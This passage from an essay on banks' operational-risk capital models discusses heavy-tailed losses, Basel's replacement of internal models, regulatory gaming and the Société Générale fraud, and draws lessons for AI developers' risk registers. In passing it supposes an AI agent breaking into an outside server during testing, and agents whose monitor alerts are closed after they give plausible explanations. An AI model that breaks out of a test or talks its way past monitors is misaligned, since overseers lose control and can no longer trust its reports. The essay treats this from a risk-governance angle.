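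The 99.99th percentile loss is hard to estimate because only one loss in 10,000 is that large. At ten losses a year, a bank would need 1,000 years to collect 10,000 losses. With ten years of records, it has about 100 losses and a 99% chance of never having seen one of the size it needs to estimate. It has to extend a curve from the losses it has recorded to losses a hundred times rarer.

*Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) derives a limit for one common family of heavy-tailed models. N observations are generally too few to reliably estimate the average loss in a tail whose probability is below some constant divided by N. If that constant is near one, 100 losses can support estimates for the worst 1% of losses, but the capital rule required one for the worst 0.01%.

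Specialists knew this while the rule was in force. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the data they had. In *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data*, Mignola (2010) called the task "extremely challenging" and many of the problems "insurmountable".

### A small change that triples the answer

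If σ is 2.8 instead of 2.5, the median loss stays at €163,000, and 68% of losses fall between €10,000 and €2.7 million. Ordinary years would look much the same, but the rare losses would be far larger.

| | σ = 2.5 | σ = 2.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost of losses under €1 million | €1.4 million | €1.3 million | 0.9 times |
| Expected yearly loss | €37 million | €82 million | 2.2 times |
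| Single loss exceeded once in 20 years | €102 million | €221 million | 2.2 times |
| Single loss exceeded once in 1,000 years | €1.78 billion | €5.42 billion | 3.1 times |
| Single loss exceeded once in 10,000 years | €7.0 billion | €25 billion | 3.6 times |

The further a figure lies beyond the losses the bank has experienced, the more it depends on σ. Even the expected yearly loss is hard to estimate reliably. When σ is 2.5, almost half of it comes from losses above €100 million, which occur about once in 20 years, so a bank that has gone ten years without one could easily underestimate its average yearly loss.

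Ten years of records would not show which σ is right. The standard error of an estimate of σ from n losses is about σ/√(2n). For 100 losses that is 0.18, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.15 to 2.85. With the error in μ included, the capital figure could be anywhere from €450 million to €7 billion. Even if the lognormal curve is the right one, the bank would need about 21,000 losses, or 2,100 years of records, to estimate the figure to within 10%.

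The number of losses matters much less. Doubling λ from 10 to 20 raises capital by 54%, while a 12% increase in σ triples it. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (Opdyke, 2014) also reports that, in practice, severity typically affects capital by orders of magnitude more than frequency does. This is unfortunate for AI developers, because a log of agents' misbehaviour can give a decent estimate of how often incidents occur but gives little information about how large the worst one could be.

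### Good estimates, too much capital

Errors in σ do not cancel out in capital over time, even though they do in σ itself. If three banks with a true σ of 2.5 estimated it as 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8, their average capital figure would be wrong even though their average estimate of σ is exactly right.

| Estimated σ | Capital |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | €0.58 billion |
| 2.5 | €1.78 billion |
| 2.8 | €5.42 billion |
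| Average of the three banks | €2.59 billion |

The average capital figure is 46% too high because overestimating σ adds €3.6 billion, while underestimating it by the same amount removes only €1.2 billion. This effect, called Jensen's inequality, arises whenever a curve bends upwards, as capital does when σ rises.

Opdyke, who ran operational-risk modelling at GE Capital, measured the effect by simulation. In each test, he chose a true distribution, generated 1,000 sets of artificial loss records from it, and calculated capital from each set. In one case, the true capital was $391 million. The 1,000 estimates averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of more than $834 million.

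The bias is larger when the bank has less data and when the tail is heavier. Across 36 test cases, it averaged 62% with about 150 losses, 38% with about 250 and 9% with about 1,000. With 250 losses, it ranged from 7% to 16% for lognormal distributions and from 57% to 76% for the generalised Pareto distribution, which has a heavier tail. Many cells in a bank's grid have at most a few hundred losses.

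This bias arises because a few enormous estimates pull up the average. The median estimate is about right, so roughly half of all banks would still hold too little capital and could not rely on the bias as a safety margin.

Opdyke proposed a correction that scales the estimate down according to the type of distribution and the number of losses. With 250 losses, it reduced the average bias from 38% to 2.4%. When the true figure was $391 million, the corrected estimates averaged $396 million, but their typical error was $466 million. A bank has only one set of records, so its corrected estimate could still be far off.

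### Choosing the curve

Opdyke's tests also assumed that the bank had picked the right type of severity distribution. Banks have to choose one from a list of candidates, and several can fit the same loss records.

The table illustrates the problem by comparing the lognormal example with a power law, under which losses grow by the same factor each time they become ten times rarer. The two distributions match at two points: the loss the bank should expect to exceed once a year and the loss it should expect to exceed once in ten years.

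| How often a loss exceeds this size | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | €4 million | €4 million |
| Once in 10 years | €55 million | €55 million |
| Once in 100 years | €369 million | €744 million |
| Once in 1,000 years | €1.8 billion | €10.1 billion |

A bank with ten years of data on large losses would struggle to tell the curves apart, yet one gives almost six times as much capital as the other.

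Banks typically fitted several candidate curves to the sizes of their losses each year and kept the one that fit best. Hadley, Joe and Nolde (2018), in *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk*, found that choosing the curve was the main source of instability in the capital figure, since the yearly number of losses tends to follow a predictable pattern. A few new losses can make a different curve fit slightly better, and the capital figure then jumps even though the business has hardly changed. Their simulations also showed that two standard statistical tests have little power to reject a wrong curve.

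Some researchers therefore check whether a curve's implications are plausible. One published rule accepts a curve only if the resulting capital is no more than 3% of the bank's assets. This rule catches absurd results, but it also lets opinions about how much capital is plausible influence the choice of curve. Hadley and colleagues prefer a check against something a bank can observe. Banks usually record only losses above a threshold, and each fitted curve implies how many smaller losses went unrecorded. If a curve implies that more than half of all losses fell below the threshold, they reject it as unrealistic. They recommend that banks at least count the small losses, which would make this check much stronger.

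An AI developer could do the same by counting trivial incidents without investigating each one. The count would help rule out bad curves, but it would not show which of the remaining curves is right.

### What one new loss can do

Horbenko and colleagues illustrate how few losses determine the result. If a bank has 5,000 losses and reads the 99.9% point directly from the sorted list, five freak losses can make the answer meaningless. Fitting a curve by the standard method does not solve this, because a single extreme loss can still have unlimited influence.

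Suppose the bank with 100 severe losses and a capital figure of €1.78 billion adds to its data one €1 billion loss from another bank. Refitting the lognormal curve then raises σ from 2.5 to 2.63 and increases the capital the bank must hold by €1.4 billion, to €3.2 billion.

According to GlobalCapital's *The madness of operational risk*, the German bank Commerzbank reported a lower capital ratio because new losses at other banks had entered the external databases that its model used.

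A loss's effect on capital also depends on which category the bank files it under. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) gives the example of penalties for rigging the LIBOR interest rate, which had reached $5.8 billion across the industry. A bank could classify these as internal fraud or as improper business practice. A huge new loss might make no visible difference to capital in one category but could "blow up" the model in another. Similarly, if an AI agent broke into an outside server during a test, the developer could file the event under security, misalignment or faulty test equipment.

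Ames and colleagues identify a further problem with incentives. After a large loss, a bank usually fixes the weakness that caused it, and so do its competitors. But the loss stays in the data, so the model's capital figure rises however good the repair was. A developer using this method would see its estimated risk rise just after it had fixed the fault, unless it adjusted the estimate for the new control. That adjustment would be a judgment, and the developer would have an incentive to overstate the control's effect.

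Robust statistics can reduce this instability. Horbenko and colleagues apply methods that cap the influence of any single loss on the estimate. But nobody can be sure whether an extreme loss is a one-off or an early example of losses to come, so a bank that limits its influence may be discarding its most important evidence.

### When the average never settles

Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite average. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that these distributions can arise from ordinary components.

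If each loss is €1 million divided by a random number between 0 and 1, half of all losses will be below €2 million. One in ten will exceed €10 million, one in 100 will exceed €100 million, and one in 1,000 will exceed €1 billion. Losses between €1 million and €10 million contribute €2.3 million to the average. Those between €10 million and €100 million are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they also contribute €2.3 million. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the average is infinite.

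Any real set of loss records still has a finite average, but that average doesn't stabilize as more losses are added. In this example, the average of 1,000 losses is typically about €2.3 million higher than the average of 100.

Statisticians describe such tails with an index, α, where the chance of a loss above x falls in proportion to 1/x^α. A lower α means a heavier tail, and the average loss is infinite when α is 1 or less. In the random-number example, α is exactly 1. The power law that matched the bank's ten years of records has an α of 0.88, so a bank could fit its data well with a curve whose average loss is infinite.

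In *The modelling of operational risk* (2004), Moscadelli analysed more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had supplied to the Basel Committee. Chen and Wang report that his estimates of α for the eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, two of them by a statistically significant margin. Other researchers have estimated α at 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents.

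Pooling may exaggerate the effect because it mixes banks of very different sizes. Horbenko and colleagues cite evidence that losses at individual banks have a finite average but infinite variance. Infinite variance alone makes an average calculated from a small sample unreliable.

Infinite averages also undermine diversification. Banks normally expect two independent activities to need less capital together than the sum of what each needs alone, because both are unlikely to have a terrible year at once. When one huge loss dominates the total, capital for two identical, independent activities is about 2^(1/α) times the capital for one. If α is 2, that is 1.41 times, or 29% less than adding the two separate figures, but if α is 0.8, it is 2.38 times, or 19% more.

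An early paper by Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, raised this problem. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) re-examines the six business lines with infinite averages in Moscadelli's study and finds signs that the penalty persists even when α differs between activities. Research on the mathematics continues, for example in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026).

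A sensible objection to all this is that no real loss is infinite. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, argue that a firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so its average loss must be finite even if it appears infinite in the data. They transform the losses to remove the upper limit, fit a heavy tail to the transformed values, and convert the result back into an average consistent with the limit.

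Capping losses helps only if someone knows the limit. Suppose losses start at €1 million with an α of 0.7, and any loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap. The average loss is €24 million with a cap of €1 billion and €208 million with a cap of €1 trillion. A bank's value is a natural cap on its own losses, but an AI company's value doesn't limit the harm it could do to people outside the company. Taleb and Cirillo's cap for wars is the world's population, and the same cap would apply to an engineered pandemic. The average would then be finite, but it would depend heavily on events that nobody has observed.

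### What a developer could safely publish

A developer's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year loss from AI would be less well supported than the banks' estimates were, because it would have no severe losses to fit a curve to. The developer could still apply the single-loss approximation to estimates from a scenario workshop.

Suppose a panel expects a serious incident once in 50 years, so λ is 0.02. It thinks a typical incident would cost outsiders $100 million and that one in ten would cost more than $1 billion. The developer needs the loss that 95% of serious incidents would not exceed, because 1 − 0.001/0.02 is 0.95. If losses follow a lognormal distribution, that loss is $1.9 billion.

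| Panel's estimates | One-in-a-thousand-year loss |
|---|---|
| Once in 50 years; one in ten costs over $1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Once in 25 years; one in ten costs over $1 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Once in 50 years; one in ten costs over $2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Once in 25 years; one in ten costs over $2 billion | $9.8 billion |

Doubling two of the panel's answers multiplies the result by five, and experts on AI risk often disagree by more than a factor of two. A developer that published only "$1.9 billion" would present one combination of opinions as a measurement. Publishing the table would be more honest and easier to audit, because a reviewer could see which opinion mattered most and ask for the evidence behind it.

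Other results from the same kind of model are more reliable, especially expected losses from frequent events. Ten years of the bank's routine losses would contain about 9,900 cases, enough to estimate their yearly cost of €99 million to within about 3%. A developer could produce similar figures for blocked jailbreaks, wrongly refused requests or minor breaches of permissions if it counted them consistently. These figures are useful for budgeting, but they don't measure the risk of catastrophes.

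Estimates of how much a change in losses would reduce capital are also fairly stable. In the bank example, halving the number of severe losses reduces capital by 36% if σ is 2.5 and by 39% if it is 2.8. Halving the size of every loss halves capital in both cases. The bank doesn't know whether it needs €1.8 billion or €5.4 billion, but it can be fairly confident that halving the size of losses would help more than halving their number. A developer could compare safeguards in the same way, such as preventing more break-ins versus limiting how much an agent can reach after one.

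Rankings are reliable when the gaps are wide. The bank's severe losses need at least 16 times as much capital as its routine ones under either value of σ. But if one AI risk is estimated at $2 billion and another at $3 billion, and either figure could be wrong by a factor of four, their order means very little. The bank's order also reverses if it ranks the losses by expected yearly loss instead of capital, so anyone who ranks risks has to say which measure they used.

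Developers could also choose measures that are less sensitive to extreme losses. Ames and colleagues suggest estimating a more modest yearly loss, such as the 95% level, and letting regulators set a multiplier to reach the level they want. In the bank example, the 95% level is the loss exceeded once in 20 years. It still doubles when σ rises to 2.8, but it is much closer to losses the bank has experienced. The multiplier still includes a guess about the tail, but it is clear that the regulators made it.

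A developer could describe how bad a disaster might be beyond some threshold by giving the median loss instead of the average. *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) applies this measure, called median shortfall, to real losses, including one set for which the average beyond the threshold is infinite. In the random-number example, half of all losses above €100 million also exceed €200 million, although the average of the losses above €100 million is infinite. The median doesn't show how bad the worst cases could be, so a register that uses it should also describe those cases in words.

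## Why did regulators stop letting banks use their own models?

An operational-risk model involves many defensible choices, and under the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA) the bank that made those choices also had to pay for the capital the model required. The Basel Committee accepted this in Basel II because it expected banks' methods to converge. The methods continued to differ widely, and in 2016 the Committee proposed replacing all the models with one formula. An outsider can check the formula against a bank's accounts and loss records, but the result depends mainly on the bank's size.

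### Waiting for banks to agree

Basel II gave banks this freedom in order to encourage a young discipline to develop. The Committee expected banks to converge over time on a narrower set of effective methods.

Banks used a wide range of methods in 2006. Two years later, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision surveyed 42 banks and found that many practices had matured, but the remaining variety still raised doubts about how consistent and reliable the capital estimates were. The survey covered choices like those below, though the examples here are invented.

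| Choice | How two similar banks could end up with different figures |
|---|---|
| Recoveries | After losing €50 million and getting €45 million back, one bank enters €50 million and the other €5 million |
| Legal cases | One bank puts a lawsuit into its model when it sets money aside, the other when it settles |
| Smallest loss recorded | One bank starts at €5,000 and the other at €50,000, so they fit their curves to different data |
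| Number of separate models | One bank models each business line, the other only the whole bank |
| Links between units | One bank assumes that bad years coincide, the other that they are independent |
| Mix of inputs | One bank relies on past losses, the other on scenario workshops |

The assumption about how losses are linked can change the capital requirement a great deal. Two units with the severe losses from the earlier lognormal example would each need about €1.8 billion of capital alone. Together they would need about €2.7 billion if their losses were independent, but €3.6 billion if their disastrous years always coincided. Such years are too rare for a bank to learn from its own records which assumption is closer to the truth.

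Some variety in banks' models was legitimate, since banks run different businesses. But the Committee thought how finely a bank divided its model might depend as much on its modellers' preferences as on real differences in risk. It also found that banks made little use of auditors to review their indicators of business conditions and controls, the input most like a risk register.

### Why the Committee gave up

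The Committee started with the simple formulas that less advanced banks used. The most basic one set capital at 15% of a bank's average gross income over three years. In October 2014, the Committee observed that operational losses had become more frequent and more severe during and after the financial crisis, while capital under the simple formulas had stayed level or fallen. A charge tied to gross income can fall when losses rise, because a crisis also reduces income.

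In March 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) proposed to withdraw the AMA as well, arguing that modelling operational risk for capital purposes was unduly complex, that the results varied too much, and that some banks held too little capital.

The variation between models also made it harder for investors to compare banks. Investors judge a bank partly by its capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. If each bank uses its own model to calculate part of its risk-weighted assets, a high ratio may mean that the bank is safe or that its model underestimates risk. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) therefore blamed the AMA's complexity and the wide range of models for eroding confidence in capital ratios.

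Neither the press release nor the summary of the proposal gave a figure for how far capital differed between similar banks. Without one, readers could not tell how much of the variation came from different risks, from honest disagreement about methods, or from banks choosing methods that suited them.

The final version came in December 2017, as part of Basel III. The Basel Committee revised the starting date in March 2020, and its current text took effect on January 1, 2023.

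### The formula that replaced the models

The new method starts with the business indicator, a measure of a bank's income and activity averaged over three years. It has three parts: interest, leases and dividends; services, including fees; and financial activities such as trading. In the 2016 version, a trading loss of €1 billion added as much to the indicator as a trading profit of €1 billion. This corrected a flaw in the old formulas, under which a trading loss could make a bank appear less risky.

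The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* then charges 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. The total is the business indicator component, or BIC. A bank with an indicator of €20 billion has a BIC of

0.12 × €1 billion + 0.15 × €19 billion = €2.97 billion

The next step adjusts this charge for the bank's own losses. The loss component, LC, is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years, after recoveries. The formula is

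capital = BIC × ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. When LC equals BIC, the expression in brackets equals e, whose logarithm is 1, so the bank pays exactly the base charge. For this bank, that happens at average losses of €198 million a year.

| Average yearly losses | LC | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | €1.61 billion |
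| €100 million | €1.5 billion | 0.83 | €2.47 billion |
| €198 million | €2.97 billion | 1.00 | €2.97 billion |
| €400 million | €6 billion | 1.25 | €3.70 billion |
| €1 billion | €15 billion | 1.68 | €4.99 billion |

The logarithm and the power of 0.8 both dampen the effect of losses, so an increase in annual losses from €100 million to €400 million raises required capital by only half. Even a bank with no recorded losses must hold capital equal to 54% of the base charge, because it could still have losses after ten years without any.

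A bank's size affects its required capital more than its losses do. If the bank with €198 million in yearly losses doubles those losses, its required capital rises by 24%, to €3.69 billion. If it instead doubles its business indicator and its losses stay the same, its required capital rises by 73%, to €5.14 billion, even though it now loses half as much per euro of business.

For banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less, the charge is normally just the base charge, whatever their losses. National supervisors can also fix the multiplier at 1 for every bank in their country, so that the charge depends only on a bank's size.

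### Too jumpy or too blunt?

The first version of the formula had a steeper scale, from 11% to 29% of the indicator, and gave extra weight to large losses. Each euro of average yearly losses counted seven times, or 14 times if it came from a loss above €10 million and 19 times if it came from a loss above €100 million.

Peters and colleagues tested this version on simulated banks. They generated 1,000 years of losses while keeping each bank's income and true risk constant. Capital could still more than double from one year to the next, and two banks with identical risks could get capital figures that differed by more than a factor of two. The swings were largest at banks whose losses had the heaviest tails, where capital sometimes reached three or four times its long-term average.

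The cause is the ten-year average. A huge loss raises the average as soon as the bank records it, then drops out after ten years. Capital falls at that point even if the bank's controls haven't improved.

A single large loss raises capital less under the final rule than under the 2016 proposal. Suppose the bank with a €20 billion indicator has many small losses averaging €100 million a year, then suffers a single loss of €1 billion. Its capital would have risen by about 33% under the 2016 proposal and rises by 21% under the final rule. Capital could rise even more under a fitted AMA model, as in the lognormal example, where one such loss from another bank added 80%.

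This steadiness makes the formula less sensitive to risk, and critics already thought the first version was not sensitive enough. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, compared two banks of similar size at opposite extremes of riskiness. Under the proposed formula, the riskier bank would have to hold at most 50% more capital than the other, while under an AMA-type model it would have to hold more than 30 times as much.

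The final formula gives every euro of losses the same weight. A bank that loses €100 million every year through thousands of card frauds has the same LC as a bank that loses €1 billion once a decade. If the two banks also have the same indicator, both need €2.47 billion of capital, although the second is far more exposed to a disastrous year. Doubling a bank's losses raises its capital requirement by at most 26%, compared with 33% in the version that Mignola and colleagues criticised.

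Unlike the AMA, the proposed formula also had no target probability. Mignola and colleagues calculated that the first formula could leave one bank covered against a once-in-a-century year and another against something rarer than once in a million years. Two banks could therefore both meet the requirement without being equally safe.

They simulated 134 kinds of bank, 100 times each, and calculated capital using both the formula and a simple internal model. Their most surprising result was that the formula's results varied more, mainly because banks with similar losses can have very different incomes.

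However, the test favored the internal model because the simulated losses followed a lognormal distribution, which the model also assumed. Real banks have to choose a distribution, and Hadley and colleagues found that this choice was the main source of instability. All three critics also worked for banks that the proposal would affect, Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse. This doesn't make their mathematics wrong, and they published enough of their method for others to repeat it.

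Peters and colleagues wanted the Committee to keep internal models and standardise how banks built them. That would have resolved some of the differences in the 2008 survey, such as whether to count losses before or after recoveries, but it could not have supplied the missing data on extreme losses. If supervisors had told every bank to use a lognormal curve, their figures would have been easier to compare but could all have been wrong in the same direction.

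### A formula can also be gamed

Banks can't choose a favourable curve under the standardised approach, but they still decide what enters the loss records. Peters and colleagues called the proposal a formidable disincentive to report losses. They warned that banks could ignore a loss, split it into smaller ones or move it to another risk category.

For the bank with average yearly losses of €198 million, each extra euro of average losses raises required capital by about €4.40. Hiding a €10 million loss lowers the ten-year average by €1 million, which reduces required capital by about €4.4 million for ten years.

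The final rule removed one reason for splitting a large loss into smaller ones. Under the first version, a €110 million loss counted 19 times, but twelve pieces of just over €9 million each would have counted only seven times. The final rule weights losses of all sizes equally, so splitting a loss helps a bank only if the pieces fall below the reporting threshold.

The Committee's other defence is to have the records checked. A bank must document how it collects loss data, and auditors must review the process regularly. A bank that wants to exclude an old loss, for instance because it has closed the business responsible, needs its supervisor's approval and must publish the number and total value of its excluded losses. Banks with an indicator above €1 billion must publish their losses for each of the ten years, even where the national supervisor has fixed the multiplier at 1. An auditor can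 check these records against invoices, court judgments and bank statements, but nobody could check the 99.9% point of a simulated distribution that way.

A bank whose loss records fail the standards must hold at least the full base charge. In the worked example, a bank with €100 million in yearly losses would then have to hold €500 million more capital, which gives it good reason to keep proper records. But a bank with €400 million in yearly losses would need €3.70 billion if its records met the standards, and could hold €730 million less if they didn't. Supervisors can prevent this by imposing a multiplier above 1. A risk register needs a similar rule, so that a developer who doesn't test a safeguard never gets a better rating than one who tests it and finds a weakness.

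### Do past losses predict future ones?

The multiplier makes sense only if a bank that lost a lot in the past is likely to lose a lot in future. Travis Hill, then vice-chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), doubted this when US regulators proposed the multiplier in 2023. "I suspect the proposal overstates our ability to understand and predict operational risk", he said, as quoted in Risk.net's *Does Basel’s op risk internal loss multiplier add up?*. Banks had an obvious interest in a lower charge, but they also objected, reasonably, that a bank may have fixed the weakness behind an old loss or sold the business concerned.

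However, Federal Reserve researchers Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis found that past losses helped predict future ones even after they accounted for a wide range of banks' financial characteristics (2023, cited in the Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity*, 2026). They suggest that past losses reflect things that are hard to observe directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its attitude to risk.

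They also found that the number of past losses was generally a better predictor than their size, probably because the number is more stable. The Basel formula uses only the total amount, so one €100 million loss affects it as much as 1,000 losses of €100,000. If the same pattern holds for AI, a developer's count of failed controls would predict its future losses better than the damage from its worst incident.

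### The United States drops the multiplier

American regulators have moved more slowly. The largest US banks still calculate their capital requirements twice, once with a general method that has no separate charge for operational risk and once with an advanced method that includes their AMA models. They use whichever result is more demanding.

In July 2023 US regulators proposed replacing the models with the Basel formula, including the loss multiplier. They paused the plan after strong opposition from the industry and issued a new proposal on March 19, 2026. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the new proposal would still end the use of internal models for operational-risk capital and would keep the business indicator, but it would leave out the multiplier. The regulators asked for comments on whether to put the multiplier back.

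Without the multiplier, a bank's own losses would not affect its charge. A bank with a $20 billion indicator would need $2.97 billion in capital whether it lost $100 million a year or $400 million. It would still have to collect and report its losses and keep an operational-risk function independent of its business lines.

Industry-wide past losses did influence the proposal. The regulators found that investment management and some related services had caused relatively few losses, so they proposed counting only 30% of the income and expenses from these activities when calculating the charge, regardless of how careful an individual bank was. In the 15% band, $1 billion of such fees would add about $45 million to a bank's capital requirement instead of $150 million.

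In the *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Risk-Based Capital Proposals* (2026), Hill, by then the FDIC's chairman, supported the proposal but still doubted that regulators could measure operational risk accurately with a complex formula, and asked for views on a simpler one. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr voted against the wider package. In the *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he counted more than 20 material ways the large-bank proposal was weaker than Basel III, but did not mention the loss multiplier.

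The regulators' own estimates complicate the claim that models produce too little capital. According to a letter from the Bank Policy Institute (2026) and four other trade groups, the regulators expected the new operational-risk requirements to be substantially lower than those from American banks' internal models. However, the general method usually gives the higher total requirement, so the models rarely determine how much capital a US bank must hold, and banks have less reason to push the models' figures down. American banks' enormous legal losses after the financial crisis may explain the high figures equally well.

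The letter also shows that once a formula replaces the models, the argument shifts to the formula's rates. The trade groups asked for a flat rate of 12% instead of the rising scale, which would reduce the charge for a $20 billion indicator from $2.97 billion to $2.4 billion. They estimated that this would cut risk-weighted assets at the eight largest banks by $272 billion, or about $22 billion of minimum capital at the basic 8% rate.

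To support their case, they compared the proposed requirements with 2008, the worst year in data from ORX, the banks' loss-sharing association. Operational losses that year came to 15.5% of revenue at eight large banks combined. The proposal and the Federal Reserve's separate stress tests would together require capital equal to 20.9% of revenue. The letter adds that the 2008 figure is too high, because it includes legal costs that banks paid over several later years.

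This comparison is weaker than it looks. The worst of about twenty years is a much milder test than the one-in-a-thousand-year standard that the AMA set. Adding eight banks together also hides how badly any one of them did, and capital has to protect each bank separately. Still, anyone can read the letter and raise these objections, whereas usually only a bank's supervisor could object to a favourable assumption inside the bank's own model.

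The proposal set no deadline for banks to comply, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported that this made it harder for risk teams to get resources to prepare. The comment period closed on June 18, and the trade groups asked that the rule not become mandatory before January 2028. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to its stress tests on September 30, but regulators do not appear to have finalised the capital rule by early December 2026, so the multiplier could still return.

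### When an estimate sets its owner's costs

A bank can get a favourable result without falsifying anything. Suppose it builds five defensible models, each equally likely to come out too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that the lowest result understates the risk is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. Models that use the same loss records share many of their errors, so the real chance would be lower, but choosing the lowest result would still bias the estimate downwards. The bias would remain even if the bank documented its chosen model perfectly and an auditor could reproduce the figure exactly.

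AI developers have the same incentive if a "low" rating lets them release a model sooner or with cheaper safeguards. A reviewer could not detect this bias just by reproducing the rating. The reviewer would also need to see the estimates that the developer rejected, or evidence that the developer settled on its method before it knew what rating the method would produce.

A regulator could avoid the incentive by rating developers on something they can't easily adjust, such as total hours of agent use. But two developers with equal use would then get equal ratings, even if only one had cut its test agents off from the internet. The Basel formula has the same defect. The Risk Accounting Standards Board gives the example of two payment businesses with similar income, one running on modern, well-tested systems and the other on ageing systems with unresolved critical audit findings. The formula's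 business indicator may not distinguish between them.

The Board, which develops ways of measuring operational risk, supports the withdrawal of the models. It suggests that regulators collect a limited set of standard facts about each bank alongside the formula, such as the results of control tests, overdue repairs and near misses. These facts would not change a bank's capital. Regulators would first run a pilot to see whether the facts helped predict later losses.

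AI developers could report similar facts in a common format, and many already have the raw data. A bank or developer would gain less by distorting facts that didn't directly affect its costs. But it might also ignore those facts, and the register would be of little use if it never changed a decision.

One compromise would be to tighten safeguards when a developer's risk estimate is high, but never loosen them because of a low estimate alone. Similarly, US regulators would accept scenarios that lowered a bank's capital figure only in extremely limited circumstances. To relax a safeguard, the developer would need test results that an outsider had checked. This would remove the reward for producing a low estimate, though a developer could still gain by not looking for evidence that would justify a high one.

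## Why did banks with registers and control teams still suffer large losses?

One danger is that a company avoids looking for bad news, but banks have also lost billions after their own systems found and reported it. Internal inspectors, a US Senate subcommittee, a board committee and prosecutors later reconstructed four of these cases in detail.

| Bank | What happened | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Société Générale, 2008 | A trader hid enormous bets on share indexes | €4.9 billion |
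| JPMorgan, 2012 | A London team lost heavily on credit derivatives (the "London Whale") | At least $6.2 billion |
| Credit Suisse, 2021 | Archegos, an investment firm, could not pay what it owed | About $5.5 billion |
| TD Bank, 2024 | The bank failed to watch for money laundering | $3.1 billion in penalties |

Under the Basel definition, the JPMorgan and Credit Suisse losses look more like market and credit losses than operational ones. But weak controls let all four losses grow, so they are all relevant to what a risk register can do.

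### The trade that nobody checked

At Société Générale, Jérôme Kerviel traded turbo warrants, which let clients bet on share prices with borrowed money. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, describes how he placed bets of his own and hid them. When he bought index futures, he entered a fictitious trade in the opposite direction, so the bank's systems showed little risk. He often gave the fake trade a start date well in the future, because the bank did not confirm such trades until a few days before they began. He cancelled each one before the bank tried to confirm it, then entered another. The inspectors counted 947 of these trades.

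By January 18, 2008, Kerviel had bet €49 billion on rising share indexes, about 390 times his desk's risk limit of €125 million. His manager had checked the desk against its limit, but Kerviel's fake trades hid the position. The bank lost €6.4 billion when it closed the bets, and his hidden profit of €1.5 billion from 2007 reduced the total loss to €4.9 billion.

Thirteen years after Barings, banks knew that a trader might place unauthorised bets, but Société Générale had missed this way of hiding them. It had no control over cancelled or modified trades, or over trades with a deferred start date, and the inspectors thought such controls would probably have exposed the fraud. A register entry for "unauthorised trading" could have included an owner, a rating and a list of working controls and still left this gap. To find it, someone would have had to work out, step by step, how a trader could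 get around the existing controls.

Kerviel's managers also thought turbo warrants carried the lowest operational risk of the activities they supervised, so in late 2007 they concentrated on rapid growth, staff turnover and another business hit by the subprime crisis. This reduced the supervision that might have shown they had underestimated the risk.

### Thirty-nine alerts and one man's answers

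The inspectors found 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades and linked 39 of them directly to the fraud. One fake trade matured on a Saturday, when markets are closed. Another had a face value of €7 billion and a fictitious counterparty.

Control staff had mostly followed their procedures, which required them to resolve discrepancies. When Kerviel explained a discrepancy or canceled the trade, they considered the matter closed. He backed up some of his explanations with forged emails. The procedures did not require staff to check whether his explanations were true or to report unusually large anomalies to a superior.

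The 39 alerts about Kerviel gave the bank little more protection than one would have, because they all depended on the same weak control, Kerviel's own word. If each alert had instead had a separate one-in-ten chance of being independently checked, and any such check would have exposed him, his chance of escaping every time would have been 0.9^39, or about 1.6%. A developer would repeat the bank's mistake if its monitors flagged an agent's behaviour and staff closed the case because the agent gave a plausible explanation.

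Other warnings also came to nothing. The derivatives exchange Eurex asked about the purchase, within two hours, of 6,000 futures contracts worth nearly €1.2 billion. The department that handled the enquiry passed Kerviel's explanation to his manager, who did not react. Four times, a more senior manager formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays but accepted his excuses. The two-week absence in the Basel guidelines is a remedy for cases like this.

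The inspectors concluded that Kerviel's superiors did not know about the hidden positions, though they found signs that a trading assistant had helped him. A bank has an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion about its managers. Kerviel insisted that his superiors knew, and a report quoted by Mediapart found it "barely plausible" that his direct superior did not. Whether managers knew matters for the design of controls, because procedures that help them notice problems do little if they prefer not to know.

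### Limits that moved with the risk

Archegos managed the fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. It bet on shares through swaps, under which Credit Suisse paid Archegos when the shares rose and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. The bank held a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos could not pay. With a 20% margin, the shares could fall by a fifth before the deposit ran out. According to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), the bank cut Archegos's standard margin from an average of about 20% to 7.5% in 2019, after Archegos said a competitor required less.

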